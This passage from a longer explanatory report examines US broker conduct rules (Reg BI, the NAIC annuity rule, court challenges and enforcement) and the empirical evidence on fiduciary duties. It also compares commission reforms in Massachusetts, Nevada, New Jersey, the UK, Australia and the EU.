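Reg BI also gives customers no new right to sue. SIFMA's chief executive argued in InvestmentNews' *SIFMA* that customers already had a private remedy in FINRA arbitration, where arbitrators decide disputes between customers and brokers. Customers can argue there that a broker violated Reg BI. But arbitration is a poor substitute for the class actions that the 2016 contract would have preserved, especially when each customer's loss is small.

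### Why did Reg BI survive in court?

Reg BI's challengers thought it was too weak. XY Planning Network, an organisation of investment advisers, sued with one of its members, Ford Financial Solutions. Seven states and the District of Columbia brought a second case. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) and Better Markets asked the court to cancel the rule, while SIFMA, the Chamber, the American Council of Life Insurers and the Financial Services Institute filed a brief defending it.

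The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the challenge in *XY Planning Network, LLC v. SEC* on June 26, 2020, four days before brokers had to comply. Judge Michael Park found two permissions in section 913. The first, broader one let the SEC "address the legal or regulatory standards of care" for brokers and advisers, and the second let it impose a uniform fiduciary standard. The challengers argued that the first only allowed the SEC to start writing a rule, and that the second dictated the rule's content. Park replied that both provisions used the word "may", and that the challengers' reading would leave much of the first without meaning.

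The law's history supported him. The House had passed a bill ordering the SEC to hold brokers to the advisers' standard, and the Senate had a bill with the broader language. Congress kept both provisions but changed "shall" to "may". Park thought the fiduciary provision still had a purpose, because the 2007 ruling on fee-based accounts had raised doubts about whether the SEC could make brokers fiduciaries.

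The challengers also argued that the SEC had dismissed evidence that investors could not tell the two professions' duties apart, even with disclosure forms. Park noted that the SEC had accepted that a uniform standard might reduce confusion, but had explained why it put choice and cost first. He called the challengers' preference "a policy quarrel dressed up as an APA claim", referring to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules.

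Confusion did help the challengers establish standing to sue. The states lacked standing because their prediction of lost tax revenue was too speculative. Ford had it because it won clients by advertising its fiduciary duty, and brokers could now advertise that they acted in customers' "best interest". Judge Richard Sullivan agreed with Park about the rule but thought that none of the challengers had standing. He observed that cancelling Reg BI would have left brokers with even fewer duties.

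Reg BI survived because Congress had plainly given the SEC power over brokers' standards of conduct. Under Park's reading, the SEC could also have made brokers fiduciaries, so the rule's survival did not depend on its being weak. Judge Jones, by contrast, found that the Labor Department had stretched a definition in ERISA and invented a right to sue. Park relied on the statute's wording rather than on deference to the agency, so the later overruling of *Chevron* does little to undermine his decision.

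The weakness of the SEC's best-interest rule affected who fought it. The four trade groups might have opposed a fiduciary rule from the SEC, and they could have looked for a friendlier court, as they did in 2016 with the Labor Department's rule. The SEC would have had a stronger legal case than the Labor Department, but it would have faced a much harder fight than it did over the best-interest rule.

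### The insurance regulators' version

In February 2020 the NAIC revised its model annuity rule, which is still called the *Suitability in Annuity Transactions Model Regulation*. The revision extended a similar standard to fixed annuities, which Reg BI mostly doesn't cover. Insurance agents must act in the consumer's best interest without placing their own or the insurer's financial interest ahead of the consumer's. They do this by meeting obligations of care, disclosure, conflict of interest and documentation.

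Its rules on conflicts are much narrower than the SEC's. An agent must avoid, or manage and disclose, any "material conflict of interest", but the definition excludes both cash and non-cash compensation, which leaves little besides ownership interests, such as a stake in the insurer. The agent must tell the customer how he is paid, but he has to estimate the amount only if she asks. In the $200,000 rollover example, if Product A were a fixed annuity, the $12,000 commission would not count as a conflict.

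The model rule requires insurers to eliminate sales contests and bonuses based on sales of specific annuities within a limited period. Under its terms, it creates no private right to sue and does not make agents fiduciaries.

The Dodd-Frank Act gave states a reason to adopt the new standard quickly, and all of them had done so by April 2025. The Act helps keep indexed annuities outside federal securities regulation in states that adopt changes to the model regulation within five years, a period that ended in early 2025. Insurers therefore had a strong interest in getting every state to adopt the new standard.

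### How have regulators enforced it?

The SEC brought its first case under Reg BI in June 2022, two years after the rule took effect. It accused Western International Securities and five of its brokers of selling $13.3 million of "L Bonds", which were unrated, high-risk debt, to retirees and other customers without a reasonable basis for recommending them. The bonds' issuer had gone bankrupt two months before the SEC brought the case. The older suitability standard already required brokers to understand a product and match it to the customer, so the SEC was enforcing a duty that existed before Reg BI.

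Two cases from 2024 relied more on what the best-interest standard had added to suitability. In February, a brokerage arm of TIAA, a large retirement provider, agreed to pay $2.2 million over its recommendations to open an IRA. The SEC found that the firm had not properly told customers that they could buy cheaper versions of some funds on the IRA's core menu elsewhere in the account. In October, the SEC found that J.P. Morgan Securities had recommended mutual funds to customers when much cheaper exchange-traded funds with the same portfolios were available. The firm had repaid about $15.2 million to some 10,500 customers, an average of roughly $1,450 each, and the SEC imposed no penalty because the firm had reported the problem itself. Under the suitability standard, both the cheaper and the more expensive products would have suited the same customers, and a case based on price alone would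 have been difficult.

Regulators' examinations suggest that many firms changed their paperwork more than their practice. In January 2023, SEC examiners reported that some firms told their staff to consider costs and alternatives without explaining how. Others had tried to mitigate conflicts only by disclosing them. State securities regulators had reported similar problems in 2021.

When a customer wins in arbitration, the award rarely shows whether the new standard made the difference. Customers often bring several claims at once, such as negligence and breach of contract alongside alleged violations of Reg BI, and arbitrators normally explain an award only if both sides ask them to.

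### A real advance, or suitability renamed?

SIFMA argued that the proposed Reg BI held brokers to a higher standard than advisers, because advisers can deal with many conflicts by disclosing them and getting the client's consent. Barbara Roper of the Consumer Federation of America replied that SIFMA would not support the proposal if it reformed brokers' practices, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA says Reg BI raises broker standard above investment adviser requirements* (2018).

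Roper's suspicion is reasonable, but industry support doesn't prove that a rule is empty, because firms may accept a modest reform to avoid a larger one. The Chamber's letter contains better evidence for her view. In it, the Chamber acknowledged that regulators had already read the suitability rule as forbidding brokers to put their own interests first. The Chamber also surveyed 15 financial companies with a combined 78.5 million accounts, and more than 60% said they would be unlikely to reconsider their products or services if the SEC made suitable changes to the draft.

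The best argument for Reg BI is that it covers more accounts. The Labor Department's rule applied only to retirement savings and never came fully into force, while Reg BI has applied to brokers' recommendations in every household account since 2020. A customer investing an inheritance gets the same protection as one rolling over a 401(k).

The enforcement record suggests that Reg BI is a real but limited advance. It works best when a firm sells the same investment at two prices, because a regulator can show that the customer got nothing for the extra cost. Most conflicts are harder to prove because the more expensive product often has an extra feature, like Product A's guarantee. The seller can honestly say that some savers would want it. Reg BI makes the seller think harder about the price, but he still has the same reason to prefer A.

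## Did the fiduciary duty help savers, and at what cost?

The best evidence on a stricter duty comes from annuities, where the duty seems to have raised savers' yearly returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. It also reduced the number of brokerage firms. The main studies could not directly measure whether people with small accounts lost access to advice, which was the industry's chief warning.

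### How the White House reached $17 billion

The Obama administration justified its rule with an estimate that conflicted advice cost savers $17 billion a year. The figure comes from *The Effects of Conflicted Investment Advice on Retirement Savings* (2015), in which the president's Council of Economic Advisers reviewed existing research. The council multiplied a loss of about one percentage point a year by the about $1.7 trillion of IRA money exposed to it.

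The council based its estimate of a one-point loss on a 2013 study of mutual funds by Christoffersen and colleagues. Funds that passed unusually large sales charges on to brokers took in more money and then performed worse. The average payment corresponded to a loss of 1.13 percentage points a year. The council settled on one point after considering three problems with that figure. Sales charges had probably fallen since the study's period, 1993 to 2009. The figure left out the extra charges that savers paid. The study also measured only the first year after a purchase, so the loss might grow or fade later.

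Other research found similar figures. In one study, stock funds sold through intermediaries trailed comparable funds sold directly to the public by 0.77 percentage points a year, and bond funds trailed by 0.90 points.

The council then made three estimates of how much IRA money to count. The table applies both the council's main loss figure and a more cautious one to each estimate.

| IRA money counted | Amount | Yearly loss at 0.5 points | Yearly loss at 1 point |
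|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds with sales charges | $1.05 trillion | $5.3 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Those funds plus variable annuities | $1.66 trillion | $8.3 billion | $16.6 billion |
| All IRA money invested with professional advice | $3.26 trillion | $16.3 billion | $32.6 billion |

The $17 billion figure is the middle row's value at one percentage point, rounded up. Two members of the council had given $17 billion as an upper limit in an earlier memo to White House staff, according to *SIFMA Questions The Numbers in White House Research on Broker Conflicts*.

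A worker who moves her 401(k) at 45 and earns 5% a year instead of 6% has 17% less at 65. The council also cited a government audit that found some advisers could earn $6,000 to $9,000 if a worker bought an IRA, but only $50 to $100 if she kept her money in the plan.

### Was the estimate inflated?

*An Inflated $17 Billion Talking Point From The DOL*, a Forbes opinion piece, called the process behind the $17 billion figure "results-oriented". A more specific objection is that the council compared people who buy through brokers with people who buy funds directly. Those who use brokers may be more cautious or less experienced, so their returns might differ even if brokers had no conflicts. The council acknowledged this limitation and relied on the Christoffersen study partly because that study linked returns to the size of the payment.

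The council also cited an experiment in which people posing as clients made 284 visits to advisers. When the client held a cheap, diversified portfolio, advisers recommended changing it about 85% of the time, compared with about 60% when the client was chasing recent high returns. This makes it hard to argue that advisers were mostly protecting inexperienced clients from their own mistakes.

Broker-sold funds did worse than direct-sold funds even though the comparison left out the sales and marketing fees that pay brokers. This counts against another objection, that lower returns are simply the price of advice. In *Conflicted Financial Advice Hurts IRA Investors*, Munnell defended the estimate with the example of two index funds that earn the same return before expenses, only one of which pays the adviser. If both are suitable, the adviser can recommend the one that pays.

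The law firm Morgan Lewis complained in *Department of Labor Retirement Initiative Fails to Consider Current Regulatory Regime* that the council had overlooked existing securities law. This is a fair criticism of the report's legal discussion, but it barely weakens the estimate, because savers earned the returns in these studies while those laws were in force.

The amount of money exposed is less certain. The council applied results from mutual funds to variable annuities, and it treated every fund with a sales charge as conflicted, although a saver can buy such a fund without advice. Even so, the lowest figure in the table is more than $5 billion a year.

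The estimate measures the cost of conflicts, and a rule could not recover all of it. The 2016 rule let brokers keep earning commissions if they met certain conditions, which would have left much of the incentive in place.

### What happened to variable annuity sales?

Egan, Ge and Tang (2020), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied brokers' sales of variable annuities before and after the Labor Department proposed its rule. Insurers pay brokers a commission to sell these annuities. Customers have no reason to prefer the higher-commission annuity when two have the same costs and features, so if it sells better, the broker's interest is the likely explanation.

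The researchers collected commission data by hand from insurers' SEC filings and matched it to quarterly sales of 2,199 annuities between 2005 and mid-2020. The average commission was 6.1% of the money invested, and average expenses were 2.2% a year. Product A in the $200,000 rollover example, with its 6% commission and 2.5% yearly cost, is therefore fairly typical.

An extra percentage point of commission was associated with 18% higher annuity sales, and a one-point cut in yearly expenses with 42% higher sales. These figures are not directly comparable, because the broker receives the commission once and the saver pays expenses every year. The researchers assumed that the saver keeps the annuity for 15 years and discounted future costs at 8% a year, which makes one point of yearly expenses worth 8.56% of the investment today. Saving the saver 1% of the investment was therefore associated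 with 42 ÷ 8.56 ≈ 4.9% higher sales, while paying the broker 1% was associated with an increase almost four times as large.

High-commission annuities might have sold well because of attractive features that the data missed, so the researchers compared different versions of the same annuity. In one quarter in late 2012, for example, Prudential sold $3.18 billion of a version that paid brokers 5.5% and $240 million of a version with the same investments and benefits that paid 2%. The commission wasn't the only difference, since the 2% version also cost slightly more and allowed early withdrawals. But across all such versions, higher commissions still went with higher sales after allowing for costs and long lock-up periods.

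Sales changed sharply after President Obama announced the plan in February 2015:

| Type of annuity | Change in sales, first quarter of 2015 to first quarter of 2016 |
|---|---|
| Most expensive quarter of variable annuities | −52% |
| Cheapest quarter of variable annuities | −9% |
| All variable annuities | −19% |
| Variable and indexed annuities together | −5% |

The department issued the final rule in April 2016, so all these changes happened before any firm had to comply. In a Deloitte survey published in March 2016, 78% of brokerage and similar firms had already begun planning or making changes. Insurers withdrew expensive annuities and introduced cheaper ones. Buyers were still avoiding expensive annuities in 2019 and 2020, after the Fifth Circuit struck the rule down.

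The rule probably caused much of the change, but the study can't show how much. The rule applied to the whole country, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. Average expenses were also already falling before 2015. They dropped well below that trend in 2016 and 2017 but had returned to it by early 2020, so the rule may only have brought forward changes that were coming anyway.

The researchers estimated the effect on savers using a model in which each sale depends on both the broker's commission and the saver's interests. They found that savers' risk-adjusted annual returns rose by up to about 0.3 percentage points, with lower expenses accounting for roughly two-thirds of the increase. The model treats indexed annuities as a single product and assumes that the value of unmeasured features stayed the same over time.

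The researchers did not know what happened to people who stopped buying annuities, so they calculated how much those people would have to lose to cancel the other savers' gain. If 95% of savers gained 0.3 points a year and 5% left the market, those who left would have to lose an average of 0.3 × 95 ÷ 5 = 5.7 points a year. That is nearly the whole 6% return in the council's example, so an average loss that large seems unlikely. But the calculation ignores any price rises on other products, and a few people could have lost a lot even if savers gained on average.

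Egan and colleagues kept the main results when they published the study in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2022.

### The annuity industry's criticism

Sheryl Moore, who runs a market research firm that tracks annuities, called an earlier draft of the study "propaganda". In *Flawed Study Captures the Variable Annuity Industry's Attention* (2020), she objected that insurers' filings list the highest commission they might pay, which they rarely do pay. She had never seen a variable annuity pay more than 8%, while the study reported commissions of up to 16%. The commission also goes to the brokerage firm, which keeps a share before paying the salesperson.

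Egan and colleagues address the first point in their 2021 revision. Some insurers had filed their agreements with brokers, and the rates in those agreements matched the disclosed maximum. Random errors in the data would make the effect of commissions look smaller than it is, but systematic errors could distort it in either direction. The researchers therefore also predicted each commission from other information, such as the insurer's commissions on life insurance, and found a larger effect. Moore's 8% ceiling is also about the 90th percentile of annuity commissions, so her disagreement over the range affects relatively few products.

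Her criticism of the sales figures comes mostly from comparing different periods. She cited industry data showing a 9% fall from 2016 to 2017, but the revised study's 19% figure covers the year to early 2016. She also said the rule was proposed in April 2016, which is when the department issued the final version.

Moore argued instead that sales of every kind of annuity fell because insurers were busy changing their technology, products and procedures to comply. That could explain part of the overall decline, but not why sales of expensive annuities fell by half while sales of cheap ones fell by less than a tenth. She added that many firms stopped selling some costly versions because they doubted those versions were suitable, and that salespeople had no say in this. But if firms stopped because of the rule, that is one of the rule's effects.

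### Brokers on either side of a state border

Some state courts had already decided that brokers owe their customers a fiduciary duty. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) measured the duty's effect by comparing states with and without it, using sales records from one of the five largest annuity companies.

States with and without the duty may differ in other ways, so the researchers looked only at counties along the borders between them. They also compared brokers with people registered as both brokers and investment advisers, who were fiduciaries on their advisory accounts under federal law in every state. If customers on each side of a border preferred different annuities, both groups' sales should differ across the border, but only the brokers' sales did.

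Variable annuities made up about three-quarters of a typical broker's annuity sales. In the 2019 version of the study, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the duty reduced this share by about nine percentage points, and brokers sold more fixed indexed annuities instead. These aren't better for everyone, because a variable annuity can earn more when markets do well. But the variable annuities that brokers still sold improved, with lower fees and a wider choice of investments. Overall, the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year.

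Places where the duty applied also had about 16% fewer brokerage firms. This fits the industry's argument that a fiduciary duty mainly raises the cost of doing business. A duty that mainly raised costs could still improve returns if the firms that left happened to give the worst advice.

The researchers tested whether the duty only raised firms' costs or also made bad advice more costly to give. If it only raised costs, some firms would leave and the rest would carry on as before, so the range of advice could only narrow. If it also made bad advice more costly, some firms would improve and good advisers might enter, so advice better than any before could appear. The researchers measured advice by the returns on the annuities sold, and found some of this better advice.

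In a 2020 revision, Bhattacharya and colleagues attributed almost all the improvement to the pressure on bad advice. They also found that the extra costs drove out some high-quality advisers, though not enough to cancel the gain. In the published version, they conclude more cautiously that both effects matter. In its simulations, advice keeps improving as the duty becomes stricter.

The result suggests that a rule can backfire if it adds paperwork without making bad advice more expensive to provide. Good advisers may then leave, and those who stay have little reason to improve.

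*The Market for Conflicted Advice* (Chang and Szydlowski, 2020) models advisers who compete for customers by offering information. In the model, banning conflicted fees improves the information but leaves customers no better off. The annuity studies are more encouraging, but the duties they examined still allowed commissions, so they don't test a ban.

### Why did sales fall in one study but not the other?

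Egan and colleagues found a sharp fall in variable annuity sales. They noted that Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi had found better returns without a fall in sales. The results differ partly because the teams counted different products. Many customers moved from variable to indexed annuities after the Labor Department's proposal, and counting both kinds reduces the fall from 19% to 5%.

| | Egan and colleagues | Bhattacharya and colleagues |
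|---|---|---|
| Duty | Proposed federal rule | Existing state court rulings |
| Comparison | Before and after, expensive and cheap annuities | Brokers and advisers across state borders |
| Data | Most US variable annuity sales | One large annuity company |
| Yearly gain in risk-adjusted returns | Up to about 0.3 points | 0.25 points |
| Main cost | 5% fewer annuity sales | 16% decline in brokerage firms |

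The kind of duty probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. The federal proposal was new, well publicised and national, and it threatened firms with class actions. Companies had to change their products and procedures all at once, as Moore described. The state duties came from court rulings, customers mostly enforced them through individual lawsuits, and firms had already had time to adjust. The federal study therefore seems to have measured the effects of a disruptive transition, and the state study something closer to the long-run effects.

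Bhattacharya and colleagues thought a federal duty would probably improve savers' returns by more than the state court rulings they studied, because state rulings are less visible and harder to enforce. They could not measure what would happen if insurers redesigned their annuities, as many did after 2015.

### Did people with small accounts lose access to advice?

The industry's main evidence was SIFMA's 2017 study with Deloitte, in which about half the firms had cut back on brokerage advice. That suggests a real change, but the share of firms doesn't show how many savers were affected. Losing a broker also didn't necessarily mean losing advice, since a firm could offer an advisory account instead.

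Moore gave a practical reason to worry about those accounts. She wrote that most investment advisers turn away clients with less than $250,000, while the average annuity sale is below $200,000. A commission can make a small account worth a broker's time, since a 6% commission on $20,000 is $1,200, while a 1% annual fee is $200 a year.

The Council of Economic Advisers argued that advice costs the same to provide however the client pays for it, so advisers could serve the same people without conflicted payments. The adviser's costs are the same, but a client who never notices a commission may refuse to pay a visible fee of the same size. The council also argued, more convincingly, that hidden commissions make conflicted advice look free, which makes it harder for cheap, honest advisers to compete on price.

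To look for harm to small savers, Egan and colleagues compared annuities with low and high minimum investments. If brokers had dropped people with little money, sales of annuities with low minimums should have fallen more than sales of those with high ones, but they didn't. This is only indirect evidence, since a wealthy person can also buy an annuity with a low minimum and the researchers couldn't see how much each customer invested. People who buy variable annuities also tend to be wealthier than average.

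The border study offers the industry some support because it found fewer brokerage firms. But the number of investment advisory firms did not change significantly, and larger brokerage firms made up more of the market. The company's data included customers' ages and postcodes but not their wealth, so this study can't settle the question either.

Losing access to a conflicted adviser can also help savers. The council described a study of an Oregon workplace plan that stopped offering brokers to its members. Members who would otherwise have used a broker became more likely to end up in the plan's default investment, which performed almost three percentage points a year better than the portfolios of the brokers' clients. Part of the gap arose because those clients held riskier investments during a period when such investments did badly. The brokers apparently knew how to save clients money,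 since they had steered them away from expensive funds when the fees did not go to the brokers.

A worker deciding on a rollover is often in a similar position. If no one advises her, she may leave her savings in a low-cost 401(k). Someone who already has an IRA usually has no such default, so losing an adviser could hurt him more.

### Does disclosing a conflict protect the client?

The Council of Economic Advisers thought that merely requiring sellers to disclose commissions would achieve little, because investors seldom read financial disclosures and often receive them too late to change their decision. A longer document can also make the important facts harder to find.

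Disclosure can even make things worse, according to research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) and Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), which the council cited. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may be more willing to put their own interests first, and so give worse advice. Their clients may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty and be more likely to follow that advice.

In the rollover example, the seller might tell the saver about his $12,000 commission and then feel free to push Product A harder. Disclosure would leave her better off only if it made her sceptical enough to offset the extra pressure. Even a saver who understood the conflict would struggle to judge how sceptical to be, because she doesn't know what he would have recommended without the commission.

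The research shows only that disclosure can backfire, and a written notice from a regulated firm may work differently from a disclosure in an experiment. Keeping the commission secret would hardly be better, since the saver would then have no reason to ask about it. The stronger conclusion is that disclosure is a poor substitute for limits on what the seller may do.

The annuity studies don't show how much disclosure added to those limits. The Labor Department's proposal combined more disclosure with the threat of penalties and made the public more aware of conflicts, and Egan and colleagues could not separate the effects of the three.

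## Where did stricter duties survive?

Massachusetts has held brokers to a fiduciary duty since 2020, and the United Kingdom and Australia have banned most commissions for investment advice for more than a decade. Nevada, New Jersey and the European Union tried to do something similar but achieved much less. These cases help test whether weak legal authority, divided regulators, lobbying or changes of government did most to defeat the Labor Department.

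### Massachusetts

The Secretary of the Commonwealth, William Galvin, oversees securities regulation in Massachusetts. In August 2018 he told the SEC that its draft of Reg BI was substantially the same as the suitability standard, and that he would write his own standard if the SEC did not adopt a strong fiduciary one. His office began enforcing the Massachusetts standard in September 2020.

The Massachusetts rule requires brokers to recommend investments "without regard to" anyone's interests but the customer's, the phrase the SEC rejected. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Massachusetts Fiduciary Rule Adopting Release* (2020) explained that brokers can still accept reasonable commissions under this wording, as long as the commissions don't influence what they recommend. The rule also presumes that a recommendation made as part of any sales contest is disloyal, whereas Reg BI bans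 only contests tied to specific securities or types of securities.

The division narrowed its proposal considerably after receiving 682 written comments. It dropped a continuing duty for brokers who receive continuing pay, a presumption against sales quotas, and coverage of insurance products. According to Potomac Law's *Massachusetts Adopts a Fiduciary Duty Rule*, the division later clarified that the rule also excludes variable annuities. The evidence that a fiduciary duty helps savers is strongest for that product.

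Robinhood, a brokerage app popular with young investors, challenged the rule after the state accused the company of breaking it. The state alleged that Robinhood encouraged inexperienced customers to trade often, partly through lists such as "100 Most Popular", and that this amounted to recommending investments. Robinhood replied that its customers made their own decisions and it gave no advice. A trial judge agreed with the company that Galvin had exceeded his authority, but the state's highest court reversed that decision in August 2023.

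In *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth*, Justice Wendlandt (2023) explained that Massachusetts securities law bans "unethical or dishonest conduct or practices" and lets the secretary define its terms. The Fifth Circuit had struck down the Labor Department's rule largely because of what "fiduciary" meant at common law. Robinhood made a similar argument, citing a 2001 Massachusetts decision that imposed general fiduciary duties only on brokers who make most of a customer's investment decisions. Wendlandt answered that the legislature could authorise protections beyond the common law. She also deferred to the secretary's judgment that investors needed the state's rule, as Massachusetts courts generally do with state agencies.

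Robinhood also argued that Reg BI overrode the state's rule, because the SEC had deliberately chosen a weaker standard to preserve investors' access to different services. Wendlandt disagreed, holding that Reg BI was a minimum. She compared it to a federal rule in a U.S. Supreme Court case that let carmakers install a simple lap belt in some seats to save money. Injured passengers could still argue under state law that the carmaker should have done more. The SEC also knew that courts in California, Missouri and other states already treated brokers as fiduciaries, and it had declined to say whether its rule displaced state law.

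The court did not decide whether Robinhood's lists were recommendations. The company settled with the state in January 2024 for $7.5 million, in a deal that also covered a data breach. As a result, no court has ruled on how far the duty applies to an app's design. The rule's effect on ordinary brokers is also uncertain. The division reported in its *Securities Newsletter Mid 2024* (2024) that many people licensed as both brokers and advisers did not know the rule existed.

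### Nevada and New Jersey

Nevada's legislature went further than Massachusetts. Under Chapter 628A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, financial planners have owed clients a fiduciary duty since 1993. A client who loses money because a planner broke that duty can sue for the loss and legal costs. In 2017 the legislature extended the duty to brokers and allowed the state's securities regulator to define which practices violate it.

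Nevada's regulator published draft rules in January 2019. SIFMA and other trade associations sent a joint letter urging it to wait for the SEC. According to a summary by ADISA, a trade group for alternative investments, the letter warned that the draft conflicted with several federal laws and would push customers from commission accounts into fee accounts. Nevada never finalised the draft, and NAPA Net attributed this to the pandemic and industry opposition. The regulator started again in 2022, but the resulting section on fiduciary duty, in *Chapter 90* of the Nevada Administrative Code, covers only investment advisers.

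FindLaw's *Fiduciary duty of broker-dealers, sales representatives, investment advisers* shows that Nevada's statute still names brokers. At least on paper, then, Nevada savers have the right to sue that the Labor Department tried to create by contract. But neither they nor their brokers have detailed rules on what the duty requires.

New Jersey's regulator proposed a uniform fiduciary duty in 2019 and let the proposal expire at the start of 2022. The brokerage industry had campaigned for Reg BI to be the only standard in the country, according to InvestmentNews' *New Jersey fiduciary rule*. The New Jersey Bureau of Securities (2021) pointed instead to the spread of trading apps, and reported that the SEC's Investor Advocate had questioned whether investor protections should depend on a broker making a specific recommendation, as parts of the proposal did. It also noted that the SEC had finished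 Reg BI and that the Labor Department would soon propose a new definition of a fiduciary. That definition became the 2024 rule, which never took effect.

Massachusetts and New Jersey show how divided authority can cause delay even when nobody challenges a regulator in court. Massachusetts used its new duty against a trading app, while New Jersey decided that such apps had made its proposal out of date.

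### The United Kingdom's commission ban

Britain's financial regulator banned commissions as payment for retail investment advice from the end of 2012, so advisers had to charge the client. The ban was part of a package called the Retail Distribution Review, which also raised the qualifications advisers needed and changed how they disclosed charges. The regulator began the review in 2006 under a Labour government, and the ban took effect under a Conservative-led one.

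The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over in 2013, later reviewed the results and found that commission no longer drove advisers' recommendations, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA*. Sales of products that had paid high commissions before the ban kept falling, while sales of those that had paid little or none rose. Products and investment platforms became cheaper, but advisers' own charges did not appear to fall.

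Evidence from platforms, the websites where people buy funds for themselves, is cleaner because a platform can't defend an expensive choice by pointing to personal service, as a broker might. Many platforms publish "best buy" lists, and until a separate ban took full effect in 2016 they could take a share of the fees on the funds they listed. Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues found in *Best buys and own brands* that platforms favoured their own funds and those that paid them more.

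Investors were sceptical when a platform recommended its own brand, but not when it recommended a fund that paid it a high commission, because they could not see the commission. After commissions were banned, costs fell and platforms' recommendation lists became a better guide to good funds. Investors' scepticism about own-brand funds suggests that people can discount a conflict that is obvious from a product's name, but it doesn't show that they would have read and understood a written disclosure.

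### Did the ban create an advice gap?

Critics of the British ban argue, as American brokers do, that people with modest savings won't pay a visible fee and so go without advice. In Actuarial Post's *Comment on FCA review on the impact of RDR and FAMR*, Steven Cameron of the insurer Aegon credited the reforms with ending commission and the suspicion of bias that came with it, but complained that too few people were getting support.

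The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that 54% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest, or about 8.4 million people, had received no formal help with investment decisions in the past year. Of all adults with that much to invest, 37% held all of it in cash and another 18% held more than three-quarters in cash. The average client of an adviser had more than £150,000 under advice. Automated advice had barely filled the gap, since only 1.3% of adults had used it in the past year.

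These figures don't show that the ban caused the gap. The FCA compared 2020 with 2017, when the ban was already more than four years old. Over that period, the number of adults taking advice rose from 3.1 million to 4.1 million. People who didn't seek full advice most often said they didn't think they needed it. The regulator also blamed weak competition, which gave advisers little reason to offer cheaper services. Still, someone with £15,000 may say he doesn't need advice partly because the fee would take too large a share of his savings. The ban may well have contributed to the gap, but its effect can't be measured without comparable figures from before 2012.

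In response, the government and the FCA have let authorised firms offer a simpler kind of help since April 6, 2026. This "targeted support" consists of suggestions designed for groups of people with common characteristics. For example, a bank might suggest investing to customers who have kept large sums in cash for years, without examining each customer's full finances. The FCA estimates that 23 million people lack the advice or guidance they need, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA opens authorisation gateway for targeted support*. Baxter (2025), in *FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026*, reported an estimate that at least 18 million would use the service within a decade. The FCA plans to review targeted support within two years, according to CMS's *Targeted support*.

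### Australia

Australia's Parliament passed the Future of Financial Advice laws in 2012, and advisers had to comply from July 2013. The laws required advisers to act in clients' best interests and to put the client first when interests conflicted. They went well beyond Reg BI because they also banned most commissions on investment products. But they let many existing commissions continue and largely exempted life insurance.

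Australia's new conservative government tried to weaken the laws in 2014 with regulations that allowed some payments for general advice. The regulations also removed the most open-ended step from the list advisers could follow to prove they had met their duty. Commonwealth Bank was then caught up in a scandal over bad advice. A few senators from small parties changed sides, and the Senate cancelled the regulations that November.

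Later inquiries mostly strengthened the ban. A royal commission led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne exposed firms that had charged clients for advice they never gave. In 2019 it recommended that Parliament end the old commissions that the original laws had exempted, and Parliament did so from January 2021. Life insurance commissions remained legal but capped.

Australia has its own advice gap. The number of advisers fell from about 28,000 in 2018 to about 16,000 five years later. The commission ban is only one possible cause, because Australia also introduced tougher education requirements in those years and its largest banks mostly left the business. A government-commissioned review in 2022 recommended simpler rules so that more people could get help, but it did not propose bringing back commissions on investments. Australia and Britain both responded to the shortage by loosening the rules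 on how firms give advice, while keeping their commission bans.

### The European Union's narrower reform

EU law barred advisers who called themselves independent from keeping "inducements", the EU's term for payments from product makers to sellers, but most sellers did not claim to be independent. The European Commission considered banning all inducements. After opposition from the industry and several governments, its May 2023 proposal would have extended the ban only to sales without advice.

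In June 2024 the Council, which represents national governments, removed even the narrower ban. It replaced the ban with a test of whether a payment is consistent with the client's best interests and a requirement to show clients what the payment costs them, according to Agence Europe's *Council of European Union adopts its negotiating position on retail investment package*. The issue had also divided the European Parliament, where the left hoped the Council would be tougher.

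EU negotiators agreed on the Retail Investment Strategy in December 2025. Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL, celebrated "key advocacy wins" in *EU reaches political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy* (2025). According to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, the final text changes the tests for inducements and requires firms to assess whether products offer value for money, but lets each country decide whether to ban inducements. National ambassadors approved it on June 5, 2026. Parliament was expected to confirm it that September, followed by a transition period, according to Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy*.

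### What the comparison can show

| Case | Legal basis | Regulators of sellers | Conflicted payment | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Labor Department | Disputed reading of ERISA | Several | Managed through exemptions | The 1975 five-part test |
| Massachusetts | Rule under a broad state law | Several | Managed | Fiduciary duty for brokers, without insurance |
| Nevada | State statute | Several | Disclosed | Duty and right to sue, without detailed rules for brokers |
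| New Jersey | Proposed rule under state law | Several | Managed | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | Regulator's rules under a broad law | One for advice | Banned | The ban, plus a simpler form of support |
| Australia | Act of Parliament | One for advice | Mostly banned | The ban, later extended to old commissions |
| European Union | Proposed EU legislation | National regulators | Partial ban proposed, then managed | Payment tests; countries may impose bans |

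Clear legal authority seems nearly essential, since each duty that survived rested on a statute that plainly allowed it. But authority was not enough in Nevada, where the regulator never wrote the rules for brokers, or in the EU, where lawmakers could have banned the payments but chose not to. The industry had less need to win in court when it could persuade the people writing the rule.

The two full bans on investment commissions came from countries with a single regulator for financial advice. Firms there could not argue that another agency's rule was good enough, or avoid the ban as easily by selling products that another agency regulated. Massachusetts kept its duty without a single regulator, but only after leaving insurance to other regulators.

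The British and Australian bans went further than anything the Labor Department attempted, so strictness does not seem to have decided which rules survived. A rule can also survive a change of government. Australia's new government needed the Senate not to block its changes, whereas the Labor Department could abandon its rule by no longer defending it in court.

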